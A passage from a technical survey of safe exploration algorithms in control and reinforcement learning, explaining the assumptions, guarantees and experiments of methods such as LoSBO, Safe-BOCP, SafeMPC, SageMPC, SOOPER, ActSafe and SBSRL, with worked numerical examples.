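The noise limit E is easier to check because the user can test one safe setting many times and see how much the readings vary. But no number of readings can rule out a larger error, and normally distributed noise has no upper limit. If E is set at three standard deviations, about one reading in 740 would be too high by more than E. The chance of at least one such reading in 30 trials is about 4%, though it causes a violation only if the algorithm then tests a setting close to the edge of what it has certified.

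Even with a valid E, a setting whose true value is just above the safety threshold may give a noisy reading below it and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues therefore suggest doubling E, which keeps the algorithm further from the threshold.

### More than three parameters: LoS-GP-UCB

Like SafeOpt, LoSBO searches a grid of settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three parameters, so Fiedler and colleagues also propose LoS-GP-UCB. In LoSBO, each reading certifies a ball of radius (y − E − h) / L around the setting tested. The certified set consists of the seed and these balls, and a run of 100 trials adds at most 100 balls.

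LoS-GP-UCB searches each certified ball for the setting with the highest upper limit on its score, then tests the best of these. The search uses ordinary optimisation software that starts from several random points. It may miss the best setting, but it can only return settings inside a certified ball, so a poor search cannot cause a violation.

LoS-GP-UCB makes the same assumptions as LoSBO, and they are equally hard to check. On functions of one parameter, it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on standard test functions with two, six and ten parameters, with 100 trials per run. In those tests they compared it only with random search, and they calculated L by evaluating the functions on a fine grid, which can't be done with a real robot.

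Exploring a large space still takes many real trials. The Lipschitz constant L must also hold for changes in every direction, so one sensitive parameter shrinks the safe balls along all the others unless the user rescales the parameters beforehand.

### Estimating the norm from data

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the norm bound but has the algorithm estimate it during the run. Before each trial, the algorithm generates many random functions that fit the readings so far to within the noise, calculates their norms and takes one of the highest as B. It also uses B in place of the Lipschitz constant, because a function with a bounded norm can change only by a limited amount between two settings.

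The number of random functions determines how sure the user can be of the result. Suppose the user wants 99% confidence that B is large enough with a probability of at least 95%. By the theorem's condition, 130 random functions are enough, and the algorithm can use the second-highest norm. If the GP intervals also have a δ of 5%, the whole run is safe with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, again with 99% confidence. The theorem does not depend on the neural network's separate estimate, which can only raise B.

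The theorem assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution, so the true function must be typical of the functions the computer generates. The user no longer supplies a number for B but accepts a belief about which functions are likely, much as Moldovan and Abbeel started with a belief about their rover's terrain.

The value of B depends partly on the user's settings. Each random function is a sum of kernel-shaped bumps. The algorithm chooses some to fit the readings and places the rest at random, with random heights between limits that the user sets. Higher limits produce functions with larger norms and therefore a larger B. Setting these limits may be easier than guessing B directly, but the user is still guessing about an unknown function.

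Readings from the safe region improve the estimate by excluding functions that do not fit them, but they cannot show that the real function is typical outside that region. If all the readings come from a smooth plateau, a function with an unusually sharp cliff beyond the plateau fits them as well as the random functions do.

Tokmak and colleagues tested the algorithm on physics simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller has to keep upright. They report better performance and safety than the state of the art. These results support using the method instead of guessing B arbitrarily, but a hardware experiment cannot show whether the functions in the next application will also be typical.

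Tokmak is also an author of the 2026 paper on norm estimation by Wenzel and colleagues. The paper states that, to its authors' knowledge, no reliable method with a solid theoretical foundation existed before theirs. They measure a function on finer and finer grids and, for each grid, calculate the norm of the smoothest function that passes through the data. These norms rise towards the true norm at a rate whose form is known from theory, so the method can fit a curve to them and use its limit as the estimate.

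This method replaces the norm bound with the assumption that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. It works for some common kernels but not for the Gaussian kernel. It also needs exact function values from across the entire range of settings, so every part of that range must be safe to sample. These conditions are realistic when engineers want to approximate a slow computer program with a faster one. A rover could use the method on a simulated map, but on Mars it would have to drive into a dangerous crater to measure how irregular the terrain is there.

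A further approach gives up the joint guarantee. The safety theorem in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) covers each trial separately.

### Accepting some violations

Safe-BOCP, the algorithm introduced in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023), makes no assumption about the smoothness of the unknown function, but the user has to accept some unsafe trials. The user chooses a rate α, and the algorithm guarantees that at most this fraction of all trials in the run is unsafe.

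Conformal prediction calibrates a model by checking how often its intervals were right, and the online version does this while the model is in use. Roughly, the algorithm becomes more cautious after a violation and a little bolder after each safe trial. It can correct a poor GP model this way, but only a violation shows that the model was wrong.

If the safety measurements are exact, the limit on the fraction of unsafe trials is certain. If they are noisy, the guarantee becomes

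P( fraction of unsafe trials ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability refers to the noise. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 30 trials, there is at least a 95% chance of no more than three unsafe trials. The joint guarantee of SafeOpt would instead mean a 95% chance of none.

The allowed violation rate α cannot be arbitrarily small in a short run. With α = 0.01 and 30 trials, even one violation would exceed the limit, so an algorithm that assumes nothing about the function could never leave the seed set.

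The noisy version replaces the smoothness assumption with a limit on how often large measurement errors occur. This is the one replacement that users can check reasonably well with safe data, because they can repeat a measurement at a known safe setting as often as necessary. The check still assumes that the sensor is no noisier at other settings, which may be wrong if an unstable robot shakes its own sensors.

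Safe-BOCP suits problems in which a violation is undesirable but reversible, such as a few minutes of poor service in a wireless network. It is a bad fit for a drone that cannot survive a crash. The guarantee limits the number of violations but not their severity, so the first one it permits may destroy the drone.

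## A car among unknown obstacles: planning with a guaranteed return

A moving car can be in a safe position and still be certain to crash, because momentum limits where it can go next. Suppose the brakes can reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop, so if it is 30 metres from a wall that it cannot steer around, it will crash whatever the driver does. At 10 metres per second, it needs only 10 metres and can stop before the wall. A safe algorithm therefore has to avoid every state from which a violation is inevitable.

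Speed and position are also continuous, so SafeMDP's return operator, which requires a finite set of states, can't be applied. The algorithms in this section instead look for a way back along one planned path at a time.

### Plans that end in a safe place

The planning method is model predictive control (MPC), which comes from control engineering. At each step, the controller uses a model of the system to plan several actions ahead. It executes only the first action, observes the new state and plans again.

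Looking ahead alone does not make the car safe. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, and plans one second ahead. At constant speed it covers 20 metres in that second, so the plan contains no collision. But the car is then 30 metres from the wall and can no longer stop in time.

The remedy is to require every plan to end in a known safe set, where a backup policy can keep the system safe for as long as necessary. For the car, this set could contain every state in which it is stopped on clear ground, and the backup policy would be to keep the brakes on. A plan to hold the speed for one second and then brake needs 20 + 40 = 60 metres, so the controller rejects it. A plan to brake at once needs only 40 metres, so the controller accepts it.

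With this requirement, the controller always has a safe action available. The proof is by induction:

1. The system starts in the safe set, where following the backup policy is already a valid plan.
2. Suppose the controller has a valid plan of T actions. After it executes the first, the other T − 1 actions still lead safely into the safe set.
3. The backup policy adds one more action at the end, which keeps the system safe. The controller again has a valid plan of T actions.

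The controller can replace this leftover plan with a better one but never has to. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility: if the planning problem has a solution at the first step, it has one at every later step. The argument requires a model that predicts exactly where each action leads, or a plan that remains valid under every error the model might make.

### Certifying a safe set with a Lyapunov function

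A car can stop, but a pendulum balanced upright falls over without constant control. Its safe set has to be a region of attraction, the set of states from which a given policy brings the system back to its resting point.

A Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, can certify such a region. If the policy lowers this energy at every state below a certain level, a system that starts below that level stays below it. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), by Berkenkamp and others, combined this test with a GP model of the dynamics. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* describes the method as collecting data to improve both the model and the policy while the certified region grows.

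Suppose a simplified pendulum's only state variable is its tilt, which also serves as the energy. At 10 degrees, the model predicts a tilt of 8 degrees after the next step, with an error of at most 1 degree. The tilt will be at most 9 degrees, so this state passes. At 20 degrees, the model predicts 17 degrees with an error of up to 4, so the tilt could rise to 21 and the state fails. If more data reduces the error there to 2 degrees, the tilt will be at most 19 and the state passes too. The region can then extend to 20 degrees, provided all smaller tilts also pass.

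The test is hard to verify because it must hold at every state in the region. A computer can check a grid of states and use a Lipschitz constant to cover the states in between, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as SafeOpt's does with the number of parameters. MPC only needs a certified region for its plans to end in, and that region can be small.

### Planning with an uncertain model: SafeMPC

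*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) applied the terminal safe set to a system with partly unknown dynamics. Its algorithm, SafeMPC, starts from a rough physical model and uses a GP to learn the model's error. The user must supply a norm bound for this error, the constraints, a safe set and a backup policy.

The controller cannot predict a single next state, so it computes an ellipsoid that contains all the states the system might be in. For the following step, it has to account for every state in that ellipsoid, and the next ellipsoid is usually larger. Its size depends on how the rough model stretches or shrinks the previous ellipsoid, the GP's interval at that ellipsoid's centre, and an allowance for how much the dynamics may differ between the centre and the edge. The plan is valid if all the ellipsoids satisfy the constraints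 and the last one lies inside the safe set.

With a single state variable and a linear rough model, the ellipsoid is an interval. If it extends r on each side of the prediction, the next one extends

r′ = |a + k| · r + w + L · √(1 + k²) · r

where a is the factor by which a deviation grows in one step without correction, k is the strength of the feedback that corrects it, w is the GP's error at the centre, and L is a Lipschitz constant for the unknown part. The table uses a = 1.2, w = 0.05 and L = 0.1.

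| Steps ahead | Without feedback (k = 0) | With feedback (k = −0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.12 |

If the safe set extends 0.3 on each side of the resting point, the controller cannot validate any plan without feedback that lasts four or more steps. Koller and colleagues therefore plan a sequence of feedback rules instead of fixed actions, so that each prediction includes the corrections the controller will make later.

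The induction also needs a small change, because Koller and colleagues cannot prove that the planning problem has a solution from each new state. SafeMPC stores its last valid plan for this case. If the solver finds no new plan, the controller takes the next action of the stored one, and follows the backup policy once that plan runs out. The stored plan is safe for every system within the GP's intervals. The real system is one of these with probability at least 1 − δ, so with at least that probability it stays safe at every step of the run.

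### Pendulum and cart experiments

Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it once it had tilted too far. The GP started with 25 measurements from the safe set. In one experiment, the user could reset the pendulum to any state before each measurement. In another, SafeMPC explored for 200 steps without resets.

Plans of four steps gave the most information in both experiments. With one-step plans, the pendulum could go only one step outside the safe set, so it soon ran out of new things to learn. With five-step plans, the last ellipsoid was so large that the controller became too cautious. A longer horizon gives the system more time to return, but the uncertainty also grows with each step, so the best horizon depends on how much the model has already learned.

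Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, added a task in which a cart had to balance a pole while moving along a rail to a target near the rail's end. They did six runs per setting, each with eight episodes of 50 steps and a reset before each episode.

The controller made two plans together, a performance plan of up to 15 steps to estimate the reward and a two-step safety plan to return to the safe set. Both had to begin with the same action. Koller and colleagues show that a simpler method, choosing the best action first and then replacing it with the nearest safe one, can fail. Suppose an agent at position 0 can stay or move one step left or right. The left position has the highest reward but is unsafe, and the right one is safe and has the second-highest reward. The agent picks left, and the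 nearest safe action is to stay, so it stays at 0 forever and never collects the reward on its right.

The comparison method had only the performance plan, with approximate limits on the probability of violations. The cost in the table measures how far the cart was from its target during the last episode, averaged over successful trials.

| Length of performance plan | Failed trials, no safety plan | Failed trials, SafeMPC | Cost, no safety plan | Cost, SafeMPC |
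|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | Over 1,000 |
| 10 steps | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 steps | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

At 15 steps, staying safe reduced performance very little. At 5 steps, SafeMPC never crashed, but its high cost-function values show that it made little progress towards the target. The comparison method failed with short plans because it ignored later consequences, and with long ones because the solver often found no solution and the controller had no plan to fall back on. These long-plan failures are good evidence for storing the last valid plan.

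These experiments provide less evidence about the guarantee itself. Koller and colleagues fixed the confidence multiplier at 2, and six complete learning runs per setting are too few to check a small δ. They also computed the cart's backup policy from the true dynamics, which the algorithm was supposed to learn. For the pendulum, the 2018 paper used a rough model for the backup policy but took the safe set from the true region of attraction. A real user knows neither the true dynamics nor the true region of attraction, and the 2018 paper acknowledges that a suitable safe set is hard to find for general systems.

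### Exploring among unknown obstacles: SageMPC

SafeMPC is given the constraints and learns how the system moves. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) treats the opposite case, in which a car's dynamics are known exactly but the locations of the obstacles are not. This is the problem SafeMDP addresses, but with continuous movement. Unlike SafeMPC, the paper's algorithm, SageMPC, also comes with a proof that the car will explore everything it can safely reach.

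As in SafeMDP, the car can measure the safety value only in the state it is in. A state is safe if its value is at least 0. The user supplies a kernel, a norm bound and an initial safe set. The algorithm forms two sets from the GP's lower limit l and upper limit u. The pessimistic set contains the states certified as safe, where l is at least 0. The optimistic set contains the states that might still be safe by a margin of ε, where u is at least ε. In the following example, ε is 0.2.

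| Place | Lower limit | Upper limit | Pessimistic set | Optimistic set | Worth measuring now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | No, its value is already clear |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | −0.3 | 0.7 | No | Yes | No, it may be unsafe |
| D | −0.9 | 0.1 | No | No | No |

The car may measure at B only if it can drive there and then on to the safe set without leaving the pessimistic set. In the car experiments, the safe set contains all states in which the car stands still on certified ground, with a small margin. The car can therefore return to the safe set by braking, without driving back to its starting point. If the certified ground extends 10 metres ahead and the brakes are as before, the car can drive at up to 10 metres per second. If a measurement extends the certified ground to 20 metres, the limit rises to about 14 metres per second.

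Suppose the car has to get as close as possible to a given destination. SageMPC repeats four steps:

1. It finds the best stopping place that the car could reach and return from if the whole optimistic set were safe.
2. It finds the best stopping place within the pessimistic set. If this is at least as good as the optimistic one, the car drives there and exploration ends.
3. Otherwise, it plans a path from the car's current state through the pessimistic set. The path must end in the safe set and pass through a place where the interval between l and u is at least ε wide, as close to the optimistic stopping place as possible.
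4. The car drives to that place, takes a measurement and plans again from there.

If C is the destination in the example, the car measures at B to learn more about C. When no place with a wide enough interval is reachable from the car's current state, the car follows its last plan back to the safe set and chooses a new target from there. Prajapat and colleagues report that this rarely happens in practice.

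The earlier induction applies here. SageMPC's lower limits never decrease, so new data can only add to the pessimistic set, and an old plan stays valid. The model of the car's dynamics is exact, so the car also ends up where the plan predicted.

### Why exploration ends

Unlike SafeMDP, SageMPC does not have to drive to the most uncertain place. It can measure anywhere the interval is at least ε wide, and this is enough to bound the number of measurements. The squares of these widths add up to at most Cβγ, where √β is the confidence multiplier, γ is the information gain and C depends only on the noise. Each measurement contributes at least ε² to the sum, so the number of measurements n satisfies

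n ≤ C · β · γ / ε²  with  C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ²)

Both β and γ grow with n, but for common kernels their product grows more slowly than n, so the exploration must end.

With the numbers from the SafeOpt example, including an information gain γ of 20, SageMPC's bound for ε = 0.1 is about 54,000 measurements, compared with more than 50 million trials for SafeOpt. SageMPC's bound is smaller because it does not depend on the number of grid points. An information gain of 20 is still optimistic, since γ would be larger after so many measurements.

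The car also explores far enough. Suppose exploration has ended, but the car could reach some place outside the region it can safely explore, and return, without leaving the optimistic set. The path to that place has to cross the edge of the region, where the lower limit is 0. The upper limit there is at least ε, because the path lies in the optimistic set. The interval is therefore at least ε wide, so the algorithm would have measured there instead of stopping.

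This argument fails if the system cannot approach the edge and turn back. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can rotate in only one direction. It would have to get close to an obstacle to learn about it, and by then it could not avoid a collision. The algorithm would keep this pendulum safe, but the theorem does not guarantee full exploration. According to the paper, cars, wheeled robots and drones can generally manoeuvre well enough to meet the condition.

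### The simulated car

Prajapat and colleagues first tested a simpler vehicle that can turn on the spot. For each of two tasks, mapping the whole area and reaching a destination, they ran 40 simulations in 10 random environments. Every version of the algorithm stayed safe and explored as far as the theorem guarantees. Replanning after each measurement was faster than returning to the safe set every time, and using the true Lipschitz constant saved more time in the mapping task.

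The simulated car had four state variables (two for position, one each for direction and speed) and two controls, steering and acceleration. It had to plan curved paths because it could not turn on the spot. In one environment it found its way between many obstacles, and in another it explored almost the whole area to get around a large obstacle. In the third, the destination was unsafe, and the car stopped at the best place it could reach without exploring everything. It violated no safety constraints in any of the three environments.

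Each plan had 25 steps. One iteration of the solver took about 10 milliseconds on a laptop, and SageMPC allowed at most 20 iterations per plan. The slowest plan took 259 milliseconds to compute, in the environment with the large obstacle, where the GP processed 146 measurements. At 10 metres per second, a car travels 2.6 metres in that time.

A slow solver need not cause a crash, because the car can follow its previous plan and stop. But the guarantee of full exploration may not hold, because the theorem assumes that the solver finds a place worth measuring whenever one exists. The planning problem usually has many local solutions, and a solver that stops after 20 iterations may miss such a place.

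The conditions were also favourable. Prajapat and colleagues generated the obstacles by drawing random functions from a GP, so the terrain matched the algorithm's assumptions. They fixed β at 3, which gives a multiplier of about 1.7. With normally distributed errors, a state that barely passes the test would have about a 4% chance of being unsafe. The obstacles were stationary. If they moved, ground the car had already certified could become unsafe, and standing still would no longer be a reliable backup policy.

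### When the car's own dynamics are unknown

In 2025, four of the five researchers behind SageMPC addressed unknown dynamics in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. Their algorithm, SageDynX, is given the constraints and learns the dynamics along a single trajectory, without resets. Each plan must return the system to the safe set under every version of the dynamics that the GP's intervals allow and every possible disturbance.

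This makes it harder to choose where to measure, because a car cannot drive exactly to a chosen state when its dynamics are unknown. SageDynX picks one plausible version of the dynamics under which a safe plan would lead to an informative state, and executes that plan. If the car ends up near that state, it takes the intended measurement. Otherwise, the deviation shows that the model was wrong somewhere along the way, and the data from the drive can correct it.

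The paper gives a limit beyond which a deviation must be informative. If the model is accurate to within e at each step and disturbances are at most η, the real path deviates from the planned one after H steps by at most

(e + η) · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under the chosen policy. With e and η both 0.005 metres and L = 1.1, the limit after 20 steps is about 0.57 metres. A car that ends up 0.8 metres off course must have passed through a state where the model was less accurate than e. After 40 steps the limit is about 4.4 metres, so the same deviation would prove nothing. Whenever L is greater than 1, the limit grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

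With probability at least 1 − δ, SageDynX keeps the system safe at all times and finds a nearly optimal policy after finitely many updates. This guarantee assumes that the agent already knows the dynamics accurately inside the safe set, which is a stronger requirement than having a backup policy there. The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of measurements that any such algorithm needs. For one common kernel, the upper bound for SageDynX matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors, which can be large. For a car with four state variables, a norm bound of 1 and ε = 0.1, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 150, ignoring constants.

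The experiments were again simulations, with ten random seeds for each task. A drone with six state variables had to follow a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances, and a car with four had to follow a race track. The paper compares SageDynX with a method that never updates its model and one that explores first and optimises afterwards. SageDynX's total tracking error, measured relative to a controller that knows the true dynamics, was about a tenth of the other two methods'. Computing a sequence of controls for the car took an average of 32 milliseconds on a laptop with a graphics processor.

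To plan this fast, the program represents the possible dynamics with a finite number of random draws from the GP, as some methods for constrained MDPs also do. The theorem requires a plan that is safe for all possible dynamics, so in practice the guarantee depends on whether the draws cover the true dynamics.

The theorem also requires a hard limit on disturbances. SageMPC assumes there are none, so its guarantee doesn't cover a gust of wind that pushes the car off its planned path. SageDynX allows for gusts up to a size the user specifies. If the limit is too low, a stronger gust can push the system out of the region the plan accounted for. If the limit is high enough to include very rare gusts, the controller must leave room for the worst one at every step, and it may find no way to leave the safe set. The limit also determines how accurately the agent can learn, because the smallest ε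 for which the theorem holds is proportional to it. The paper suggests replacing the hard limit with a probability distribution over disturbances, which would make the controller less cautious but weaken the safety guarantee.

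## A real race car and simulated robots: guarantees with learned neural models

SafeMPC and SageMPC have to plan while the system is moving, and their GPs get slower as data accumulates. They can handle a simulated car with four state variables, but not a robot that learns to walk or one that relies on camera images. Three newer algorithms, ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL, train a neural network to choose the actions, so the robot does not have to plan as it moves. In their larger experiments, neural networks also replace the GP as the model of the dynamics, and the safety proofs do not cover these networks.

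The guarantee is also weaker because all three algorithms work with a constrained MDP, where the budget d limits only the expected total cost of an episode. They are designed to meet the budget in every episode, including the first, and someone resets the system between episodes.

Wendl, As and colleagues introduced SOOPER in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) and tested it on a real race car. Before any learning starts, SOOPER needs a backup policy that meets the budget. The car's backup policy was trained in a simulator. It steers around obstacles at a safe distance and collects little reward.

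### When the backup policy takes over

At each step t, the learned policy proposes an action a in the current state s. The agent takes this action only if

(cost so far) + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so later costs count less. Q(s, a) is a deliberately high estimate of the cost from this step on if the agent takes action a and then follows the backup policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the backup policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

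Suppose the budget is 10 and discounting is negligible.

| Step | Cost so far | Estimated cost from here on | Sum | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | Learned policy |
| 20 | 2 | 6.5 | 8.5 | Learned policy |
| 21 | 2 | 9 | 11 | Backup policy |

At step 21 the learned policy proposes to cut between two obstacles, and the sum exceeds the budget, so the algorithm switches to the backup policy. The switch comes in time because the test at step 20 already included the cost of following the backup policy from step 21 on, and the expected total was at most 8.5.

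SafeMPC ensures that every plan ends in a safe set of states. SOOPER instead estimates the safety cost that the backup policy would incur from the current state, so it doesn't need such a set.

The estimate has to be high enough to cover every version of the dynamics that fits the data, but finding the worst of these is not practical. SOOPER therefore predicts the future with its average model and adds a penalty to the cost of each step:

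cost + λ · σ(s, a)

where σ(s, a) is the model's uncertainty about the next state. Wendl and colleagues prove that, if λ is large enough, the penalised cost is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible model.

### The safety theorem and its assumptions

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. It assumes that:

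- the noise in the dynamics is independent at each step and follows a bell curve,
- the user knows Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the reward and the cost,
- the user knows a norm bound B for the dynamics,
- the backup policy meets the budget under every version of the dynamics that the prior knowledge allows, and
- the model is calibrated, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ its error intervals contain the true dynamics for every state and action in every episode.

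The proof uses induction, like the one for SafeMPC. At the first step, the backup policy meets the budget by assumption. Whenever the learned policy's action passes the test, the agent could switch to the backup policy at the next step and still meet the budget in expectation. The agent therefore always has an acceptable way to finish the episode.

The δ in the theorem is the chance that the data produce a misleading model. Even if the model is not misleading, the budget limits only an average over the random events within an episode.

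The theorem's value for the penalty is

λ = C · γ / (1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β / σ₀

where n is the number of state variables, β is the confidence multiplier, σ₀ is the standard deviation of the noise, and C is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a bound on the kernel. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 4 and σ₀ = 0.1, λ is about 12,000. Suppose the backup policy has a true expected cost of 5 and the budget is 10. Over a long episode, the penalties stay below the remaining 5 only if the model's uncertainty averages less than about 0.000004 per step. Reducing a GP's uncertainty that far would take more than 500 million readings around each point, so the backup policy would drive almost all the time.

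In the experiments, λ is a setting to be tuned. Wendl and colleagues tried several values on a task where a cart must swing a pole upright. Higher values kept the cost within the budget more reliably but earned less reward.

### Practising in a simulator that ends at the switch

The learned policy trains in a simulator built from the learned model, where it can try dangerous actions without harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the switching rule would hand control to the backup policy. The agent then receives a deliberately low estimate of the reward the backup policy would have earned from there.

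Suppose a car can take a shortcut worth 60 points or a wider route worth 45. The shortcut triggers the switch to the backup policy after the car has earned 10 points, and the backup policy would earn at least 20 more. With the early ending, the shortcut is worth 30 points in the simulator, so the agent learns the wider route. Without it, the shortcut's simulated value would be 60, although the real car would never complete the shortcut. Once more data has reduced the uncertainty, the shortcut may no longer trigger the switch, and its simulated value then rises to 60.

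The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the backup policy whenever it can earn more reward without it. The simulator has no separate safety constraint, so standard reinforcement learning software can train the policy. Wendl and colleagues also ran a version without the early endings, on the cart-pole task and the simulated race car. In that version, costs stayed high because the agent got no signal that it was triggering the backup policy. With the early endings, the agent used the backup policy less as training went on.

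To collect useful data, the agent also receives a bonus proportional to the model's uncertainty. Less uncertainty means a smaller penalty in the switching rule, so exploration makes more actions available. Wendl and colleagues prove that the regret after N episodes, compared with the best policy that meets the budget, is at most of order

Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ is the information gain. If Γ grew slowly enough to ignore, four times as many episodes would halve the bound on the average loss per episode.

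This result also requires that, from every state, the backup policy incurs no more cost than the best policy. Otherwise, SOOPER may find only the best policy among those that always leave enough budget to switch to the backup. The safety proof does not need this condition.

### From simulated robots to a real race car

In the main simulated experiments, the agent's backup policy was trained with the wrong dynamics. The five tasks came from a race-car simulator and two standard collections of robot tasks, Safety Gym and RWRL. In the Safety Gym tasks, a robot has to reach a target and incurs costs for entering hazard zones, hitting vases or knocking them away at speed. Wendl and colleagues changed the strength of the robot's motors after training the backup policy and before SOOPER started learning. For the race car, they trained the backup policy on a model that left out how the tyres grip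 the ground, and SOOPER then learned on a model that included it.

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other methods that started from the same backup policy. One of these, SAILR, also hands control to a backup policy when an action looks dangerous. The other two, CRPO and a primal-dual method, are standard solvers for constrained MDPs and give no guarantee during learning. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, while the other methods did so only on some. Wendl and colleagues plot the violations but give no figures for their size. Where another method met the budget, SOOPER earned at least about as much reward.

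Each reported cost was an average over 128 episodes, and each experiment had five runs with different random seeds. This is a suitable test of expected cost, but individual episodes could have gone well over the budget.

| Experiment | Source of the backup policy | Result for SOOPER |
|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | Training with altered dynamics | Within budget on all five |
| Cart-pole, seen through a camera | Training on images with altered dynamics | Within budget, near-optimal reward |
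| Safety Gym navigation | 2 million recorded transitions | Within budget, more reward than the other methods |
| Real race car | A physics simulator | Within budget, about twice the backup policy's reward |
| Real race car | 25,000 recorded transitions | Within budget, near-optimal reward |

In the camera task, the agent received three successive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. A previously trained network compressed the images into a short list of numbers, and the model predicted those numbers instead of new images.

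The real car was a fast remote-controlled model that received commands 60 times per second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and delays in the controls and motion-capture system made it harder to steer. Over five runs, SOOPER learned to get roughly twice the reward of its simulator-trained backup policy, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout. The second experiment on the car used a backup policy learned from about ten minutes of recorded driving.

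The cost depended on the car's kinetic energy when it hit a tyre, so a fast collision added much more than a gentle touch. The car could therefore hit some tyres and still stay within the budget.

Wendl and colleagues also combined the switching rule with CRPO, which was safe but learned more slowly. This fits the theory, in which the rule provides the safety and the simulator with early endings improves the reward. In another test, the robot had to find a target half the usual size. A backup policy that only braked kept it safe, but SOOPER learned faster with one that could already reach the larger target. Agents that started with an untrained policy failed to learn the task within 200 episodes.

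SOOPER also stayed within the budget when Wendl and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. These errors violate the theorem's assumption about noise, so the result shows some robustness that the proof does not guarantee.

### Expanding from one safe policy to the next: ActSafe

ActSafe is an earlier algorithm from the same research group, and its theory is closer to SafeOpt. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, treat whole policies the way SafeOpt treats settings. They start from a set of safe policies and certify a new policy π if some certified policy π′ satisfies

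P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

P(π′) is the expected cost of π′ under the worst plausible dynamics, and D(π, π′) bounds how far the cost of π could exceed P(π′). If the budget is 10 and P(π′) is 7, the algorithm can certify every policy π for which D(π, π′) is at most 3.

That may be a very small step. For two policies whose actions differ by a small amount e in every state, D is

T · (L₁ · e + T · C · L₂ · e / σ₀)

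where T is the number of steps in an episode, C is the maximum cost per step, σ₀ is the noise, and L₁ and L₂ are Lipschitz constants for the cost and the dynamics. With T = 50, a noise of 0.1 and all the other constants equal to 1, a D of 3 corresponds to a difference of about 0.00012. An error of a thousandth in each action could, as far as the formula can tell, use up more than the entire budget.

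For a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe only explores within the certified set, choosing the policies whose predicted trajectories are most uncertain. It then pursues reward. The algorithm's rewards may be poor at first, but As and colleagues prove that it is safe throughout and finds a near-optimal policy after finitely many episodes. SOOPER pursues reward and information together, so Wendl and colleagues can also bound the reward lost during learning.

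As and colleagues also built a practical version on Dreamer, which learns a neural model of the environment and trains a policy inside it. On Safety Gym and RWRL tasks, including some with camera images, they report significantly fewer violations than with other methods, which is a weaker result than no violations.

### Testing a policy on many sampled models: SBSRL

SBSRL, the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues from May 2026, replaces the search for the worst plausible model with a finite number of random ones. It works as follows:

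1. Before learning starts, it draws M random versions of the dynamics from the GP.
2. Before each episode, it trims every version so that it stays within the GP's current intervals.
3. It considers only policies whose expected cost is at most d − Δ under all M versions, where Δ is a safety margin.
4. Among these, it considers only policies whose trajectories have at least a set amount of uncertainty, and picks the one with the highest predicted reward.
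5. It runs this policy for an episode and updates the GP. When no policy is both safe and informative enough, it stops exploring and chooses the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

The uncertainty requirement replaces the exploration bonus. If the highest-reward policy is already informative enough, the requirement has no effect. On a pendulum task, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

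The safety proof needs at least one of the M versions to lie within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. Nobody has to know which one it is, because the policy must meet the budget under all of them. The margin Δ covers the remaining difference. For this to happen with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n · (B²/2 + φ)))

where n is again the number of state variables and B is the norm bound. The small-ball exponent φ describes how rarely a random function from the GP stays within ζ of its average everywhere, a chance of exp(−φ).

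For example, a cart-pole has four state variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. If B is 2 and φ is 3, the exponent is 4 · (2 + 3) = 20, so each random version has at least an exp(−20) chance, or about 1 in 485 million, of being close enough. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm needs about 1.45 billion versions. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of state variables.

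| State variables | Guaranteed chance per version | Versions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 22,000 | 66,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 485 million | 1.45 billion |
| 7 | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 4.8 quadrillion |

Vignola and colleagues used 30 versions in their GP experiments and 5 in their neural network experiments. For the cart-pole example, the formula guarantees only a 1 in 16 million chance that at least one of 30 versions is close enough.

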